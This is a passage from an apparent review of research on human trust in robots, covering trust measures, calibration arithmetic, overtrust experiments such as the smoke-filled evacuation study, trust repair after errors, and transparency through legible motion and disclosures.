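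Two of the custom questions that de Souza and colleagues quote measure different things. One asks how much the participant would trust "an automated system", and the other asks how trustworthy the robot appeared. A person could give a low answer to the first and a high answer to the second without contradicting themselves, since the first is about machines in general and the second is about the impression a particular robot made. If two studies used these questions and got opposite results, the wording alone might explain the difference.

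Established scales don't always agree. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) gave two of them to people who had just solved puzzles with a small talking robot. One was a shortened version of Schaefer's scale, and the other came from research on industrial robots and included items on feelings such as unease. The ten people whose robot answered questions but offered no encouragement gave it an average of 59 out of 100 on Schaefer's scale and 39 on the industrial one. If two teams had each reported one of these averages, a reader would probably have concluded that one team's robot was better than the other's.

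Differences between groups are easier to compare than raw scores. On both scales, people reported more trust in a version of the robot that offered encouragement and help. A specific custom question can also be reasonable. Malle and Ullman accept that a single item may be enough when it names the action, as in "Do you trust this robot to give you the right tablet?" But combining the answer with a score for kindness does not produce a valid measure of trust in robots.

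### What people do with the robot

Behaviour can show trust without a questionnaire. A robot might help a woman with her medication, for example. She complies if she takes a tablet when it tells her to. She relies on it, in the narrow sense that Kohn and colleagues use, if she lets it work without correcting it. She delegates if she lets it sort her tablets for the week when she could do so herself. All of these suggest trust. Taking the pillbox back (intervention) or ringing the pharmacist to check (verification) suggests distrust.

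Researchers can count these actions as they happen, without interrupting her, but each action can have causes other than trust. Busy people may go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare, and people tend to rely more on themselves when the risk is high. There is some evidence that people check more when they have too little to do. A woman whose hands are too stiff to open her tablet bottles may delegate the task to a robot she doesn't trust because she couldn't take her tablets otherwise.

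Response time is also an ambiguous measure of trust. A quick decision to take the robot's advice suggests trust, but a slow response to an alarm may suggest it too, if the person was slow because she had stopped monitoring the robot. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response times as mixed.

Another method borrows a game from economics. The participant receives some money and can send part of it to a partner, knowing that the amount may triple. The sum sent serves as the measure of trust, and the participant has something real to lose. But the game seems a poor guide to whether people would let a robot lift them out of bed, since a person might trust a robot to lift them without trusting it to share money.

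### What the body shows

Sensors, unlike questionnaires, can take readings continuously. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, is associated with more trust in automation. Researchers have also tried using heart rate, eye movements and brain signals.

These signals don't always agree with what people say. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier experiments with automated vehicles. In one, people spent longer watching a parking system that they said they trusted less. In the other, heart rate, behaviour and stated trust in a self-driving golf cart hardly matched. Eye movements are clearly connected with trust, because people watch what they doubt. Heart rate also responds to stress and workload, so it would be particularly hard to interpret in a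 stroke patient exercising with a robot.

No known brain signal is specific to trust. Stites and colleagues recorded brain activity while people watched a simulated program make mistakes in a simple letter task. One late response was stronger when the mistake came from a program that was right 90% of the time than from one that was right 60% of the time. This difference could reflect surprise rather than trust. In one of the conditions with the less reliable program, however, people with a weaker response reported more trust, so the strength of the response would be hard to interpret as a measure of trust.

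### Calibrated trust

People can trust a robot too much (overtrust) or too little (undertrust) for how reliable it is. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the robot's actual reliability. To tell which of these is present, researchers need to know both how often the robot is right and how people respond to it.

Suppose a medication robot tells its user to take a tablet 100 times, but a tablet is due only 80 of those times. These numbers are invented, and a real robot that was wrong this often should not be used. Ruth and Joan each have one of these robots, and each follows its advice 95 times.

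| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth follows | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| Ruth refuses | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Joan follows | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Joan refuses | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, and underreliance is the share of right advice that she refuses:

- Ruth's overreliance is 19/20 = 95%, and her underreliance is 4/80 = 5%.
- Joan's overreliance is 15/20 = 75%, and her underreliance is 0/80 = 0%.

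Suppose a robot gives Ruth and Joan 100 pieces of advice each, 80 of them right, and each woman follows 95. Ruth follows 95% of the right advice and 95% of the wrong advice, so her refusals are no better than random. Joan refuses only when the robot is wrong, perhaps because she knows that the blue tablets are for mornings. Joan makes 85 correct decisions (80 + 5). Ruth makes 77 (76 + 1), fewer than the 80 she would make by always obeying the robot. A study that recorded only how often people followed the robot would give both women the same score.

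Joan still relies on the robot too much, since anyone who follows 95 instructions when only 80 are right must follow at least 15 wrong ones. If she could spot all 20 errors, she could follow just the 80 right instructions and make every decision correctly. But knowing that the robot is right 80% of the time is of limited use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong. If Ruth cut back to 80 instructions at random, she would follow about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and would make only about 68 correct decisions.

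The right amount of reliance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an unnecessary tablet does five times as much harm as a missed one, always obeying the robot causes 100 units of harm (20 × 5), ignoring it completely causes 80, and Joan's pattern causes 75. If the drug is dangerous, a user who knows exactly how reliable this robot is could still sensibly refuse to use it.

To fill in such a table, someone has to know which advice was right. For advice about tablets, a pharmacist could work this out from the prescription and the robot's log. It is much harder to judge whether a companion robot was right to suggest that a person ring their sister.

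### When stated trust and behaviour disagree

Ruth obeyed the robot 95 times, and this might be consistent with her rating her trust in it at only 3 out of 7. Kohn and colleagues describe research suggesting that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than they are confident in themselves, so Ruth may have little trust in the robot but even less in her own memory. Likewise, people who follow an unreliable robot in a staged evacuation may trust it, or they may just not know where else to go.

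Questionnaires can overstate how much a humanlike appearance increases trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an on-screen adviser when it looked more human. But whether they trusted its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Other experiments have found that stated trust and behaviour are closely related. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that they generally go together, but how closely varies widely. It is therefore worth measuring both and trying to explain any disagreement, instead of picking whichever measure gives the better result. In Ruth's case, a researcher could ask how confident she is about managing her tablets without the robot.

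### Trust over weeks

Most of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed used still images or imaginary situations, with little live interaction. Even people who meet a real robot usually meet it only once. A single measurement can't show whether someone will still trust the robot after its first serious mistake, or will have stopped checking its advice by the sixth week.

Suppose the medication robot is right 90% of the time in its first month and, after a faulty software update, 70% of the time in its second. A user who believes throughout that it is right 80% of the time trusts it slightly too little in the first month and too much in the second, and only the second error could put her in hospital. Averaged over the two months, her trust looks perfectly calibrated.

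Repeated measurement would show whether a user's trust changes over time. Malle and Ullman recommend a 10-item version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) for this, and Kohn and colleagues describe an even simpler method in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Ayoub and colleagues object that questionnaires at intervals don't capture how trust adapts unless the answers also change the interaction in real time. That seems too demanding, because a weekly score could still show that a user's trust had stayed the same while the robot got worse, even though it would miss a problem that lasted only an afternoon.

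### Trust scores and trustworthiness

Even a perfect measure of trust would describe only the user's state of mind, and people can trust a robot that doesn't deserve it. In Heron and Lau's experiment, the encouraging robot scored 18 points higher than the plain one on Schaefer's scale and 28 points higher on the industrial scale, but the people who worked with it were not reliably more accurate at the puzzles. The extra trust may have been justified, because the encouraging robot also gave more helpful guidance and fewer unhelpful answers. The trust scores alone could not show whether people were responding to the help or to the compliments.

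A high trust score in a manufacturer's advertising shows that people like depending on the robot. A care home considering a medication robot also needs to know how often it offers the wrong tablet, what it does in uncertain cases and who receives its recordings. Residents' ratings on a scale from 0 to 7 don't provide that information, and the residents who trust the robot most may be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

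## What makes people trust a robot, and why do they follow one that is wrong?

A resident may give a medication robot a high trust score because of its record, its manner or the fact that a nurse brought it in. When researchers pool their studies, they find that the robot's performance has the strongest influence on how much people say they trust it. But in several experiments, people still followed a robot's instructions after watching it perform badly.

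### What the pooled studies find

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) sorted the influences on trust into robot, human and setting factors, with the setting including the team and the task. It divided the robot factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as size, personality and resemblance to a human.

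In experiments, factors related to the robot had the largest effect on trust, with a Cohen's d of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the setting and −0.02 for the person. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.67 means that the average participant in the more trusting group trusted the robot more than about 75% of the other group did. Other studies reported only correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

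A later, larger analysis by Hancock's team, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), confirmed the three categories. The last column of the table gives its correlations as listed in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026). They are best treated as approximate, because Kalluri gives the number of studies in the analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

| Influence on trust | Experiments, 2011 (d) | Correlations, 2011 | Correlations, update |
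|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.71 (2 studies) | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.60 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.47 (8 studies) | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.45 |
| Person | −0.02 (2 studies) | 0.09 (7 studies) | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Setting | 0.47 (5 studies) | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Performance comes first in every column, but the 2011 experimental figure for it rests on only two studies. The 2011 experimental figure for the person also rests on two, one of which found practically no effect (0.01) and the other a large negative one (−0.88). Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics don't matter, and the update did find that they do. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), the two human factors the update added were how well people expect the robot to perform and how satisfied they are with the interaction. Counting these as facts about the person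 is a little odd, since a better robot would presumably improve both.

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled studies from 2011 to mid-2020. Trust was most likely to rise in studies where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was. The other studies had people disclose personal information, play games for money or stand near a large robot. However, the differences between these situations were not statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain.

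Poor performance can make people unwilling to use a robot. Hancock and colleagues mention SWORD, a military robot deployed in Iraq in 2007 that soldiers never used in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. They also mention a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it Purple Hearts.

It is less clear whether people trust a robot more when it acts on its own. McKenna and colleagues cite research in which people found autonomous robots more threatening and less trustworthy than non-autonomous ones, though this also depended on whether the robot suited the setting. Kim, Anthis and Sebo's two conflicting studies, described earlier, suggest that results also vary because researchers mean different things by autonomy. For example, a person might welcome a robot that reasons well but still want a human to control it.

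Nearly all the trust data in the 2011 analysis came from questionnaires that people filled in once, after meeting the robot. The analysis is therefore better evidence of people's opinions of robots than of when they will obey one.

### Attentive robots

A robot's manner can make up for some of its mistakes. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, paired 80 students with a robot dog to search a patch of ground for cubes marked with the key to a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog. For some students it found useful cubes, while for others it found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or chose useless ones. With each student, it also either followed them around, dancing when they found a useful cube and hanging its head when they didn't, or kept its distance and ignored them.

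Each student then solved nine visual puzzles, seeing the dog's recommended answer before giving their own. The dog's first three recommendations were right, but five of the last six were wrong. Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had searched with a competent one. Those whose dog had been both incompetent and inattentive followed it less.

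The behavioural difference between the two incompetent dogs was borderline (p = 0.05), so the finding needs replicating. The questionnaire showed the same pattern much more clearly. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive, incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the inattentive, incompetent one. Some thought that a dog able to sense their mood must be sophisticated. Others sympathised with it, and one said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

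The competent robot dog's partners also followed its wrong answers on abstract puzzles, even though finding cubes in the bushes is no evidence of skill at them. People seem to generalise from whatever they have seen a robot do well. This matters for a care robot that chats fluently and also hands out tablets, because its fluency may lead people to trust it with their medication.

Manor and colleagues see attentiveness as a useful way to maintain trust while a robot is still learning, and give the example of a warehouse robot arm that leans and gestures cheerfully towards a worker. That seems a poor place to use it, because the worker needs to stay wary of the arm if it makes occasional errors, and friendly gestures could make her less wary.

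The dog had a hidden operator, so it never misunderstood anyone by accident. The talking robot in Heron and Lau's puzzle experiment had no operator, and in five of the 29 sessions its speech recognition failed so often that conversation broke down. The higher trust in the encouraging version, reported earlier, is based on the other 24 sessions, where the advantage was about 13 to 15 points out of 100 after adjusting for people's prior attitudes and fluency in English. With all 29 sessions included, the advantage fell to about 7 points on both scales, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 16.

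Leaving out the failed sessions is reasonable if the question is how people respond to encouragement they can hear. The smaller figure is more relevant to a school deciding whether to buy the robot, because some of its pupils will also be hard for the software to understand. Even in the successful sessions, communication broke down in nearly a quarter of exchanges.

### Following a robot through smoke

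In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen guide badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the study's real purpose. A researcher asked each of them to follow a robot to a conference room, where they would fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was brightly coloured and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Another researcher controlled it from out of sight.

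In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly. In the version the institute describes, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had come in through.

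All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide badly. The researchers had expected those 13 not to follow it. In their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

All 13 people followed the robot, which is strong evidence that most people in this situation would, but not that everybody would. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5% of the time.

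It is also debatable whether they were wrong to follow the robot. Gizmodo pointed out that they might have thought it was programmed to send them to the best exit, perhaps because the fire was near the way they had come in. The robot did point to a real exit, so nobody in the main experiment had clear evidence during the emergency that it was wrong.

The researchers then ran smaller follow-ups with the remaining 16 of their 42 volunteers, looking for a failure that would stop people from following the robot. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. According to the institute, the volunteers still followed it in the emergency, however badly it had performed beforehand.

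In another experiment, the robot made its mistake during the apparent fire itself, pointing to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. By Gizmodo's account, two of the six participants squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. Six people are too few to show how common each response is, but two did follow the robot, and waiting beside it in smoke could be as dangerous as going the wrong way.

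### Orange juice in the plant pot

People also comply with faulty robots when there is no emergency. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which a home companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically, then made unusual requests of participants. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, the study had 40 participants and took place in the university's robot house, where the robot asked people to throw away a pile of unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant pot.

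The robot's faults significantly affected what participants thought of it, but the university reports that the vast majority still did what it asked. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the faults had worked as a warning.

The university's description of this as blindly following the robot is too strong. Doing something odd in somebody else's house is weak evidence that a guest would let a robot throw away her own post. When she pours juice on a plant, she may think that the request is silly, but that the plant isn't hers and the researchers must have a reason. She can also take the letters out of the bin again.

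### Three robots and a line

In both experiments, participants could assume that the robot, or whoever had programmed it, knew something they didn't. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) removed that possibility in *Children conform, adults resist* by asking people a question they could answer by looking.

Researchers adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s. In Asch's design, participants see a line and say which of three others has the same length. The answer is obvious, but they speak last, after several people who secretly work for the researcher and all give the same wrong answer on most rounds. In Asch's first experiment, participants went along with the wrong answer 32% of the time.

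Vollmer and colleagues had 60 adults do the task either alone, with three human accomplices, or with three small humanoid robots. On the 12 of 18 rounds where the group gave a wrong answer, the human accomplices made participants significantly less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots were significantly less accurate than the others, but only when the robots were wrong. Distraction would probably have lowered their accuracy on the other rounds too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's wrong answers matched the robots'. With two wrong lines to choose from, about half might have matched by chance.

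The study had no group of children with human accomplices, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether robots sway children more or less than classmates do. It also included no one between the ages of 9 and 18. There is little research overall on children's trust in robots. Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, started with 414 papers and could use only 20 studies.

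### Why people follow

Robinette's team suggested that people saw their robot as an authority figure, and that the time pressure of an emergency made them more likely to trust it. People may also think machines don't make mistakes. Or volunteers may trust the experimenters to keep them safe, and follow the robot because it is part of the experiment. The main evacuation experiment varied only how well the robot had guided people beforehand, so it can't separate these explanations, though comparing it with the other studies helps a little.

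Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, since people also poured orange juice on a plant at a robot's request when they were in no hurry. It may still make people more obedient. The contrast with the earlier simulations fits this, but the simulations also lacked real smoke and a physical robot, and either could explain the difference. A cleaner test would keep the building and the robot the same and change only the urgency.

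The role of authority is harder to assess because the robot had several sources of it. Its job was written on its side, it had lights and pointing arms, and a researcher had earlier told people to follow it. An experimenter's endorsement is evidently not enough by itself to make adults conform, because researchers seated the robots at the table in Vollmer and colleagues' study and the adults ignored them. The children in that study may have gone along with the robots because an adult had put them there. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it would still be a form of peer pressure, with the robots acting as proxies for their owners. The distinction would make little practical difference in a classroom, where the teacher would be endorsing the robot too.

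Alan Wagner, one of the evacuation researchers, thinks people believe robots know more than they really do and "would never make mistakes". Taken literally, this doesn't fit the evidence, because some volunteers had heard that the guide robot had broken down, and Manor and colleagues told their students that the dog was still learning and might be wrong.

People may accept that a robot makes mistakes and still assume it has information they lack. For example, someone could reasonably think that a robot that navigates poorly is connected to the building's fire alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the evacuation researchers' view that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" despite its errors.

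This would also explain why adults followed a robot through smoke but didn't go along with robots when judging lines, where they could see the answer for themselves. However, in an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, which Vollmer and colleagues describe, four robots failed to sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge. So uncertainty alone doesn't make adults defer to robots. They may also need a reason to think the robot is better placed to know, and a small humanoid has no obvious advantage in judging the length of a line.

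Volunteers may obey a robot because they trust the experimenters, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. A student in a university building has good reason to think that nobody will let her come to harm, which could account for much of the obedience in both the evacuation and the robot house. This trust doesn't make people do whatever a robot indicates, since two of the six people sent to the dark room left by another route. But researchers can't put people in real danger to remove it. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) discusses the practical and ethical challenges of evaluating whether robots can win people's trust.

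It would help to compare the robot with a cardboard arrow or a stranger in a high-visibility jacket. If people followed the arrow just as readily, the experiment would have shown very little about robots and more about how students behave in laboratories.

The remedy depends on why people follow a robot that is wrong. If they obey because they are rushed, more practice drills might help. If they assume that the robot has information they lack, it would be better to tell them what it can detect. People who follow it only because they trust the experimenters may need no remedy, although at home they might trust the manufacturer or the hospital in much the same way.

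### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Outside emergencies, a robot's mistake often reduces trust, and designers want to know how to restore it. Suppose a medication robot offers a man the wrong tablet and his daughter notices. The robot could apologise, explain that it misread a smudged label, deny responsibility and blame the pharmacy, or promise to check each label twice.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a four-legged robot's apology on 30 people. In one task the robot fetched bricks for a small wall, and in the other it went to count the bricks left in a storage area. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire several times during each task.

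The robot's failures sharply reduced trust. After it apologised, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. At 44%, for example, trust that had fallen from 80 to 55 would rise to 66. The robot routinely apologised after failing, so it is hard to tell how much trust would have returned without an apology.

Trust recovered mostly on questions about interaction and communication. Ratings of competence recovered only partly, which makes sense because an apology doesn't show that the robot can count bricks correctly. Trust changed more among the younger participants, but those changes were shorter-lived, and the repair lasted longest among participants in their mid-20s. These differences are tentative because the sample was 30 people split by age, and a repair that lasts through a laboratory session may not last until the following week.

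Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Kalluri describes work by Esterwood and Robert, who found that after three violations, none of the four strategies fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. They also found that apologies worked better on people who thought robots could feel emotion, and explanations worked better on people who thought robots had intentions. An apology may therefore work partly because people falsely believe the robot feels regret, and the daughter might find "I'm sorry" less convincing if she remembered that it doesn't.

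### When repair does harm

Restoring trust in a robot is a good outcome only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it, though researchers usually count any recovery of trust as a success. Suppose the medication robot fills 200 cups a month and gets 4 of them wrong (these numbers are invented). After the first mistake, the daughter checks every cup and catches every error. Then the robot apologises, and the apology persuades her to check only half of them. The robot still gets 4 cups wrong a month, so about 2 of them now reach her father, who is less safe than he was before the apology.

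In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. Teams were most productive in a scenario about recovering from lost trust, even though their trust was only 38.2. The simulated people followed the programmer's rules, so these numbers aren't evidence about real teams, but they illustrate why a designer shouldn't treat rising trust as a sign that a problem has been solved.

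Trust is worth repairing when a robot's fault has been fixed but people still distrust it. If engineers have replaced a faulty sensor on a rehabilitation robot, a stroke patient who still refuses to use it is missing therapy for no good reason. An explanation can help him if it is true and the new sensor works. A promise to do better is useful only if someone has changed the robot so that it can keep the promise. Denial is riskier, because if the robot wrongly attributes its own mistake to the pharmacy, the daughter will start checking the pharmacy's work instead of the robot's.

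If the fault is still there, the robot should make people more careful. Ayanna Howard, who worked on the evacuation study, argued that designers should make robots reduce people's trust when that trust puts them at risk. For example, a guide robot that had got lost on the way to the conference room could switch off its pointing arms and tell people to leave by the marked exit.

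## Does transparency help people trust a robot only as far as they should?

Transparency is the degree to which people can learn what a robot is, can do, intends and has done. For example, a guide robot that switched off its pointing arms after getting lost would give people information they could act on. Hardly anyone opposes transparency in principle. *IEEE P7001*, a paper about a draft transparency standard, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that transparency can help turn blind trust into "justified trust", where a robot can do what people expect of it and gives them enough information to understand its behaviour.

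Experiments only partly support the idea that transparency helps people trust a robot the right amount. Some disclosures help people work with a robot without making them trust it more. Others lower trust, but nobody has shown that the lower level is more appropriate.

### Five things to disclose

| What people can learn | Example | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is a machine | A tutoring robot tells a child that it has no feelings | Children, and adults who might take it for a friend |
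| Who controls it now | NEO's ear lights change colour when a remote expert connects | Everyone in the room, including visitors |
| What it can do | A medication robot can read labels but can't tell when someone is ill | The user, and the nurse who decides which jobs to give it |
| What it intends | A feeding arm shows which piece of fruit it is about to pick up | Anyone within its reach |
| Why it acted | A log shows why the robot offered the wrong tablet | The nurse, the engineer and the accident investigator |

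A robot can disclose some kinds of information and not others. NEO's lights show that an expert is connected, but not what the expert can see. People also need different information at different times. A nurse needs to know a medication robot's limits before she gives it a job, while someone sitting beside a moving robot arm needs to know its target early enough to pull their hand away. An engineer can usually wait until the next day to learn why the robot acted as it did, as long as there is a record of the reasons.

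Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach point out that users who don't understand a technology may not feel that it lacks transparency, so they may not ask for more of it in user tests. A manufacturer that surveyed satisfied owners could wrongly conclude that they understood its robot.

### Movement that shows where the robot is going

A robot can show its intention through how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

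Suppose a woman is sitting beside a robot arm that is about to pick up one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres in front of its hand, the red one 10 centimetres to the left and the blue one 10 to the right. The robot's goal is the blue cup. The most efficient path is a straight line, which is also what she would expect if she knew the goal. But the straight lines to the two cups start close together, so at first she can't easily tell which cup the robot is reaching for. A legible path makes the goal clear sooner by swinging out to the right and then curving back to the blue cup.

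The robot predicts what she will infer by assuming that she expects it to move efficiently. This is the reasoning a shared-control arm applies to its user, turned round. If efficiency means a short path, a cup becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it:

P(cup | path so far) ∝ P(cup) × e^(progress towards that cup)

Here, progress is how much closer the hand is to the cup than it was at the start. The example measures it in units of 5 centimetres, which is an arbitrary choice, and treats the cups as equally likely at first. The legibility score is then the average probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early moments:

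legibility = sum of (weight × P(true goal | path so far)) ÷ sum of weights

The table compares the straight path with one that is 8, 13 and 14 centimetres right of centre at the second, third and fourth moments.

| Distance forwards | Weight | P(blue cup), straight path | P(blue cup), curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 2 | 71% | 89% |
| 30 cm | 1 | 88% | 95% |
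| **Weighted average** | | **60%** | **69%** |

The curved path is about 4 centimetres longer, but a quarter of the way through the reach it already makes the blue cup nearly three times as likely as the red one to be the target. The robot finds such a path by starting with the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score, so nobody has to program it to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the idea with online videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Legible paths had a small but real advantage, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for direct ones on a score that rewarded quick, correct answers. Random guesses would have averaged 2.5.

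One difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as efficient for a robot. When researchers asked five people how they expected the robot HERB to reach for one of two objects, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

Exaggerating a robot's movement too much can make its goal less clear. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They identified the goal more confidently when the path was moderately exaggerated than when it was extremely exaggerated, and the extreme path made them more likely to think the robot was going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the robot may depart from the efficient path.

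A robot's surroundings also limit how clearly its movement can show its goal. If there are three objects in a row, the clearest path to the middle one is straight, because a curve to either side suggests that the robot is reaching for the object on that side. In one of their simulations, the most legible path passed closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. That may be acceptable beside a vase, but a feeding arm shouldn't pass closer to somebody's eye to make its goal clearer.

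### Working beside a legible robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues' *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* tested whether legible motion helps people who have a job to do, which videos can't show. In the study, 18 people filled tea orders with the robot HERB. HERB reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and motion that merely reached the cup without hitting anything. For this last type, the researchers chose the least legible of several computer-generated paths.

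When the cups were close together, participants took 33% less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish the whole order significantly faster, partly because some hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version, but they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy.

People rated the erratic motion lower on trust, yet most were comfortable working next to a robot that moved this way. The researchers suggest that being in a laboratory may have led them to trust the robot too much. Some also saw a purpose in its twists and turns, so people may invent intentions for a robot whose movements don't reveal them. One participant thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, another said it had "tricked me", and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

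Legible motion gives the woman with the two cups more time to react. If she had asked for the red cup and the robot reached for the other one, she could see the mistake early and stop the arm. She can tell from the arm's path which cup the robot has chosen, but not whether it chose for a good reason.

### Showing the robot's guess

The movement of a shared-control arm may not reveal its guess about what the user wants. In their 2026 study, Belsare and colleagues compared four ways of showing this guess:

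- a single box on a screen around the object the robot thought the user wanted
- boxes around all the possible objects, with a confidence score for each
- a voice that named the object whenever the guess changed
- a voice that also gave confidence levels, such as 60% for the bottle and 40% for the cup

The 25 participants also used the arm without feedback, and steered it by joystick without assistance. In one task, they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other, they sorted three items from a cluttered group of six into the correct recycling bins.

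With each of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the participant's goal more of the time than without feedback, and it changed less often. The displays did not differ significantly on either measure. The same software made the guesses throughout, so people must have steered differently when they could see or hear the robot's guess. Knowing only the most likely object was enough to get this benefit.

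Only the single box in the recycling task raised trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. No display did so in the shelving task. When participants compared the two kinds of feedback directly, they said they understood and trusted the robot more with pictures than with speech.

Participants' preferences depended on the task. For the tidy shelves, 52% preferred the screen with all the confidence scores, and 24% preferred the single box. For the cluttered recycling, only 16% preferred the scores, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant had liked the numbers in the first task but never looked at them in the second. Detailed speech was the least popular display in both tasks, and one person found it so distracting that they couldn't concentrate.

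Three of the four displays therefore improved coordination in the recycling task without significantly raising trust, which is a good reason not to judge a display by its trust score. The study doesn't show that any of them improved calibration, because the researchers did not vary the software's reliability and check whether trust changed with it. The participants were also mostly young men who could hold a game controller in both hands. A person with limited neck movement, who may be unable to look back and forth between the arm and a screen, might do better with a voice.

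### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

Displays like these show what a robot intends to do. Telling people that it is a machine raises a different problem, because they can know this and still credit it with a mind. In earlier research, children who had watched someone program a robot later attributed feelings and free will to it.

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues' *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020) tested more specific information. At six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-awareness, for instance that robots can only say what is in their computer. She told the other half unrelated facts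 of the same length, such as that fairy tales often feature dragons. The robot behaved identically in both groups.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Unrelated facts | Facts about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| The robot is humanlike | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| The robot is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It feels like being with someone | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
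| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences except the one for closeness were significant. Children may have rated the robot as less humanlike partly because they were repeating what an adult had just told them, but this is a less likely explanation for trust, which the adult hadn't mentioned. The children seem to have changed their minds about what the robot was while liking it about as much as before.

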